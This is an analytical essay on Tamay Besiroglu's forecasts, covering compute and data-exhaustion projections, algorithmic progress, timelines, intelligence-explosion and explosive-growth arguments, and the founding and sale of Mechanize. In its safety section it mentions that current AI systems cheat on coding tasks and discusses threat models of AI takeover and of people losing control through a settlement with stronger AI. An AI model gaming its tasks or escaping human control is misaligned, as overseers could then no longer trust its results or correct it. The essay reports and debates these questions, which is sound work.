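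Outside estimates run high partly because of how they are made. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If algorithms have improved since the reference models, the curve overestimates the compute a newer model used. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, marked as speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Kaplan's disclosure covers only 2026 models, so it does not refute that figure, but it makes the lower part of the range more believable.

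The disclosure does not contradict the fivefold trend either, because that trend tracks the five largest models by compute, and a model can be among the best without being among the largest. OpenAI had already released such a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Grok 4, the biggest run, had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Compute grew roughly in line with the trend, but it has become a poor guide to which model is strongest.

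Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. At 40% utilization and an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, far below the $1 billion that would have met the training-cost milestone in the 2022 bet. Much of Anthropic's remaining spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research but argued that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

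Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, extrapolating from Grok-3, the first model known to do so. Besiroglu did not write that projection. The date is a month away, but the projection will be hard to check if companies keep their compute figures private. Companies could also break the trend by choosing to slow down. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

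### When will the text run out?

The projections of data exhaustion come closest to forecasts, because they give dates. In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos, Besiroglu and other colleagues published the first version of *Will we run out of data?* They estimated how much text and how many images people had produced, and projected the growth of training datasets in two ways, by extending the historical trend and by calculating how much data developers could use efficiently with the projected compute. They concluded that models would exhaust high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully selected web pages, "likely before 2026". Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060.

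In 2024, Epoch AI pushed back its projection of when training data would run out. If trends continued, developers would train models on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of data to make them cheap to run.

Most of the change came from the supply side. In 2022 the group had assumed that high-quality text was roughly half web pages and half curated collections, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could be better training material than the curated collections. Because the web is much larger, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Further experiments showed that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which multiplied the estimate by another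 two to five. Together these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, and the revised central estimate was around 300 trillion.

The 2022 projection of demand for training text held up well. A model's training compute is roughly six times its parameter count times the number of tokens it is trained on. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it was trained on nearly 16 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the group's 2022 count of the whole stock of good text. Developers continued training with text that the 2022 definition had excluded. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in 2026. If the first version is read as a forecast that developers would be short of good text by 2026, it was wrong because its definition of good text was too narrow.

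The period in which the 2024 paper projected that data would run out has only just begun. The scaling report of the same year estimates a larger supply, since it adds images, video and audio and projects that the indexed web, at 500 trillion words, will grow by half by 2030. Smaller training runs would postpone exhaustion further. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to 27 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the revised stock. If other developers are making runs of that size, the projection's condition that trends continue is no longer met, and 2032 could pass without showing whether the projection was right.

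### How fast do algorithms improve?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how much less compute a language model needs each year to reach the same performance. They collected more than 400 models evaluated on three standard collections of text, and could use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The study did not cover gains that come after pretraining, such as those from fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

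Their starting point was a scaling law for a model's loss L, the logarithm of its perplexity:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. The team modeled algorithmic progress by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. If better methods doubled both effective parameters and effective data every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

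"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over five years, the slow end of that range would reduce the required compute 20-fold and the fast end about 4,100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier applied a similar method to computer vision and found a halving time of nine months.

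The choice of equation adds uncertainty to the estimate and to anything based on it. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. In the version they chose, with an R² of about 0.91, a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In other versions, progress changes the exponents, so a method may help a large model more than a small one. These had R² values of 0.88 to 0.91, so the comparison gives little basis for choosing between the two accounts of progress.

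Tom Davidson shows why the difference matters with an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, they might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5, because the rest of the gain depends on the larger scale. Estimating how fast AI would improve with a fixed stock of chips requires the smaller figure. Davidson thinks the correction is small for companies that measure their progress every few months. It could be much larger for a study like that of Ho and colleagues, whose models span eleven years and eight orders of magnitude in compute.

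A later study that Ho led without Besiroglu, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, which means the required compute halves every 4.6 months, just outside the 2024 interval. The team placed many benchmarks on a single scale of ability, so their estimate can capture improvements in problem-solving that perplexity misses. For example, Anthropic's data show nearly identical pretraining losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index as 130, 133 and 140. Conversely, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in measured abilities.

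Ho and colleagues concluded that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms to progress up to 2023. Kaplan holds that algorithms have dominated in recent years. Both can be right, since compute per run was growing four- or fivefold a year in the earlier period and many strong models now stay below 10^26 FLOP. How much algorithms have contributed to these models depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the 2.8-fold annual rate had continued, a run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to about 235 times GPT-4's training compute with the methods of March 2023. At sixfold a year, it would be equivalent to nearly 4,000 times as much, a good part of the 10,000-fold increase that hardware could deliver by 2030 according to the 2024 scaling report.

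## Long timelines, explosive growth and the founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, as Besiroglu and Ege Erdil were leaving Epoch AI to start Mechanize, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked them when they expected a "drop-in remote worker". Erdil said around 2045, meaning AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely. Besiroglu was "a little bit more bullish" and suggested shortening Erdil's timeline by five years or 20%. Taking off five years gives 2040, and taking 20% off the 20 years that then remained gives 2041.

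Patel's show notes attribute "2045+ timelines" to both guests, which is four or five years later than Besiroglu's forecast. His forecast is also for less than full automation, because it covers only remote work and excludes physical jobs. Besiroglu distinguished AI that can do all remote tasks from AI that can do most of them, and gave no date for the latter.

Besiroglu's earlier timelines are less clear, since the 2023 concession of the bet did not include a new date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how well-known forecasters' medians moved between 2023 and April 2026. It defines the milestone as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, but FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception. The definition fits some of the forecasters only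 loosely, so the chart is better evidence of direction than of exact years.

A later press article, *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, draws on a New York Times interview. It reports that the company's founders thought full automation of labor could take 10 to 30 years (2035 to 2055, counted from 2025). The article is a weak source because it misdates the company's founding to 2024. The range also covers three people with different views, and Erdil and Barnett had recorded a podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, about how their dates differed.

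Besiroglu does not appear to have given a new date in 2026, so the April 2025 forecast is the latest that is his alone. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's median for full automation at 2040, five years earlier than the date Erdil had given for remote work. It is unclear whether Besiroglu's forecast has also changed.

### Counting the abilities that AI lacks

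In the Patel interview, Besiroglu reasoned from the number of large abilities AI had gained. Over about ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason about code and mathematics. This is roughly one large ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in compute.

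Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act autonomously, and a human-like understanding of images and sound. At the old pace of one new ability every three years, AI would have all three around 2034. But they would also require nine more orders of magnitude of compute, and Besiroglu thought compute could grow by only three or four before data centers and power plants absorbed a sizable share of world output. That limit pushes the date past 2034.

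Patel objected that the latest abilities had taken little extra compute, perhaps 1% more to turn a language model into a chatbot or teach it to reason. Besiroglu replied that this was true only in hindsight, because in 2015 a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of data and much faster ways to run a model, and nobody had them.

The reply is fair, but the assumption that each new ability takes three orders of magnitude more compute has held up badly. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under about five times GPT-4's training compute, or less than one order of magnitude more. Those models can do a great deal that GPT-4 could not. Compute used for experiments and synthetic data has also grown, so the new abilities took more total compute than the training runs suggest. Even so, a forecast that ties future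 abilities to the size of training runs now looks too slow.

### Why mathematics came first

Besiroglu's other reason for expecting a long wait was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for AI, and the reverse. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement, perception and the pursuit of goals. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess and formal mathematics are far younger, so people are not very good at them and their performance is easier for a machine to match.

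Besiroglu argued that excelling at competition mathematics is a weaker sign of other useful abilities in AI than in people. His example was OpenAI's o3-mini, which seemed to be the best model at competitive programming but not the best at helping someone write code. Patel countered that long-term planning is also a recent human ability, since no animal can book a flight, and that AI might therefore acquire it soon. Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people differ from them mostly in having culture and language, which give people better material to learn from.

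Results in mathematics have since tested part of this. Erdil said in April 2025 that reasoning models had produced no interesting recombination of ideas from different fields, despite having more knowledge than any person. Besiroglu made the narrower claim that they solved neatly separated problems well but were poor at inventing new conceptual schemes. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes AI producing hundreds of important results, many by connecting ideas across fields. In the fall of 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Erdil's observation is now out of date, but Besiroglu's claim still has support from the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes as finding very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions".

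None of this refutes the paradox, which predicts that mathematics will fall early. Besiroglu's 2025 bet that AI would write top-quality number theory papers by 2030 is consistent with a date of 2040 for all remote work. There is less evidence on older abilities. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing struggle to run a business among the year's main pieces of evidence. Running a business is the kind of long, messy task that Besiroglu expected to be hard.

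Besiroglu also said it would be "a substantial update" to his views if AI could download a newly released game, with no tutorials online, and play it to the end. At the time, Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red* and still get stuck there for 48 hours. Patel reports that in the November 2026 discussion, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store during 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, it will come about 13 years before Erdil's median date for full automation, which means either that much will remain to be automated after AI gains those abilities or that his median should move even earlier.

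### Could AI research speed itself up?

People with shorter timelines often reply that AI only needs to do AI research, not every job, because the improved AI can then work out the rest. Such a feedback loop could cause an "intelligence explosion", a term Besiroglu disliked. He compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which would leave out the simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

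His more technical objection concerns compute. It is easiest to see by adding a term to the knowledge production function from his dissertation:

dA/dt = δ · A^φ · L^λ · C^κ

A is now the quality of AI software, L is research labor and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets more copies run, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates if φ and λ add up to more than 1 and slows if they add up to less.

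Besiroglu told Patel that estimates from computer vision, language models and older kinds of software left it unclear which case holds, even assuming experiments did not matter. He thought experiments mattered a good deal. Software had improved at about the same rate as hardware for decades, and both sped up with deep learning. Most important methods came from organizations with many chips, and several, including the transformer, were ways to use more chips effectively.

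Patel had an answer to this too. Better software lets each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. In the equation, C then grows with A as well, and the sum that matters becomes φ + λ + κ. Including κ can determine whether growth slows or speeds up. For illustration, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, then without κ the growth rate of software efficiency will have fallen by 37% by the time software is 100 times as efficient.

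The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described to Patel a survey in which researchers said they would make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. This implies a κ of 0.32. If the compute needed for experiments shrinks in step with software efficiency gains, the growth rate in the example rises 2.75-fold instead of falling.

Erdil did not trust the survey, because a researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries by those who kept theirs. The answers may therefore not describe what would happen if the whole industry had too few chips. The equation also assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing compute, and Erdil expected this to stop being true after enough orders of magnitude. Besiroglu wanted laboratories to publish what happens when they give teams different amounts of compute, but he doubted that even this would settle the matter,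 because nobody scales one input so far ahead of the others.

His skepticism about a software-driven explosion also depended partly on his long timelines. When Patel asked how likely such an explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high," because AGI that early would have had to come mostly from software. Evidence against his long timelines therefore weakens his case against an explosion.

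There is now more such evidence. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. In 2025 Erdil doubted that AI was accelerating research much at all, a doubt that no longer looks tenable for Anthropic.

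A doubling in one year is still not an explosion. Anthropic's compute was also growing, so the finding cannot show what would happen with a fixed stock of compute. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) still argues against an imminent takeoff. Patel thinks AI research suits current models especially well, because laboratories mostly want methods that work and do not need new theory. If he is right, the models' inability to invent conceptual schemes matters less than Besiroglu supposed. In November 2026, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20%, compared with Kokotajlo's figure of over 50%.

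### Why growth would then be explosive

Besiroglu expected AI to take decades but forecast large economic effects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed the case that AI could raise economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution eventually did.

The core of it is a standard description of output:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is now the level of technology in the whole economy. With α at 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the new machines lack workers. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Today an economy can build more machines by investing, but it cannot manufacture workers.

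AI that substitutes for people removes this limit, since a company can buy more of it. If $100,000 of hardware does work worth $50,000 a year after running costs, an economy of such workers that reinvests 60% of their output grows by 30% a year and doubles in under three years. Some of the output also pays for research, which raises A and makes the next round of investment more productive. Output then rises more than in proportion to inputs, so growth can keep accelerating until something else runs short. Erdil and Besiroglu added that automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a large jump in output.

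In the 2025 interview they used China as a partial illustration. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods while the country accumulated capital and adopted foreign technology, but its workforce did not multiply. Besiroglu said that with AI, capital and labor would scale together.

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions, and slow automation. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They left open how severely governments would regulate AI, how tightly physical inputs would constrain production, how much superhuman abilities would be worth, and how quickly automation could happen. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but thought it was too early to be highly confident of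 it.

By 2025, Patel described them as convinced. Erdil argued that people overestimate the effect of regulation because they think of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which would have doubled the economy. Besiroglu expected wide support for automation because many Americans own homes or retirement accounts that would gain enormously in value, and because wages could stay high "for a while at least". His argument is less reassuring for workers who have neither a home nor a retirement account.

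The long timeline and the explosive forecast both follow from the belief that the economy needs many inputs at once. AI has to acquire many abilities before it can replace workers, which takes time, and once it has them, labor stops being the scarce input. But the same belief is also a reason to doubt explosive growth. If a fixed stock of chips can limit software progress, then land, energy and permits can limit an economy full of AI workers. The founders answer that broad growth expands most inputs together, whereas a software explosion would have to happen without more hardware. This is reasonable for energy and factories, but less so for land or the time that legislatures take.

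### From measuring automation to selling it

In 2022 Besiroglu warned that overconfidence about short timelines could push people into hasty action. Epoch AI grew partly out of his frustration, he told Patel, with the quality of discussion about AI's future and with MIT's bureaucracy. He also wanted an organization that could work on questions academics found hard to publish. Mechanize is committed to speeding up AI progress, whereas measuring it required no such commitment. Besiroglu told the New York Times that the founders wanted to automate the whole economy "as fast as possible", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*.

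*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) attributes the unreliability of AI agents mainly to poor training data, and the company's method follows from this diagnosis. A model would first train on records of professionals at work, because without them it would fail every task and receive no useful reward. It would then practice in simulated workplaces that grade its results. The founders expect richer and more varied workplaces to produce more general ability.

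Grading is the difficult part. A program can check whether new code passes a set of tests, but it is much harder to score whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an engineer has understood a customer who doesn't know what they want. Erdil and colleagues therefore expected AI to write most code soon but to take over the engineer's whole job much later, possibly after it had taken over a large share of other white-collar work. In May 2026 Mechanize released a harder test, in which an agent has 24 hours to write from scratch an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

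Kevin Roose, who interviewed the founders for the New York Times, doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if AI is close to learning as people do, there is little point in building a separate training environment for every skill. The founders think AI will come to learn that way by training in enough of these environments.

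In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist, whoever is working on them. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminum, and rival filings for the telephone reached the American patent office on the same day. They argue that societies can forgo a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States largely did with new nuclear power, but not one that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They place full automation in the second group because a robot that cleans rooms alone can be copied a thousand times, while a tool that helps a cleaner still needs the cleaner. They conclude that hastening automation is good because it would bring medical cures and great abundance.

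Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. The original essay's examples are consistent with this. Two people inventing the telephone at the same time suggests that the telephone was coming, but it is little evidence about whether society could have prepared for it first. Barnett and colleagues also concede that opposition can delay a technology. A delay is most of what critics are asking for when they worry that AI is arriving before anyone knows how to control it.

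### The safety objection and the money

The announcement of Mechanize angered people who had seen Epoch AI as a neutral source on AI risk. Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, telling Besiroglu that this was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and calling him a traitor. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, was less surprised after listening to the interview. Thezvi thought the beliefs behind the company were mistaken, above all that AGI is far off and its problems easy, but that anyone who held them would almost certainly think starting it was a good idea.

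In response to the fear of an AI takeover, Besiroglu argued that differing values alone do not cause wars. Conflict also requires something like a misjudgment of the other side's strength, or a claim that neither side will trade away. Since war is wasteful, he expected powerful AI and people to reach a settlement. Patel pointed out that people could also lose control through a peaceful settlement, by accepting meager terms from a much stronger party. Besiroglu found a peaceful transition much less worrying, because people might still gain from a far larger economy. Erdil added that current AI systems mostly behave well, and Patel replied that they also cheat on coding tasks.

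Besiroglu also doubted that safety work could improve the very long run. Borrowing a question from the economist Robin Hanson, he asked what someone in the 1500s, knowing only what they knew then, could have done to make today's world predictably better. He thought people now were in an even worse position, and called the prospect "pretty hopeless". Patel offered the British campaign against slavery as a counterexample, and Erdil answered that industrialization would have ended slavery anyway. Even if Erdil is right about slavery, the argument concerns distant centuries and does not address the fear of losing control of AI within a decade. Much of the founders' answer to that fear is that AGI will take longer.

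Erdil has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' views. In November 2026 he still thought it too early to pause AI development, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilization needs a workable plan for the transformation AI might bring, according to Patel. Besiroglu did not take part in that discussion.

Besiroglu and his co-founders had money at stake in these arguments. Mechanize sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so the claim that AI lacks good ones is also its sales pitch. Long timelines are a less obvious selling point. The company's listed investors include Patel, who disclosed his investment in the 2025 interview, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, whose ideas Patel draws on in his 2026 essay about AI research.

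In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). By August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the company, which had about 35 people, as Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Under the planned terms, Mechanize would keep its technology, and Google would license it and hire some of the staff. Google completed the deal in September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him as working at Google DeepMind since August.
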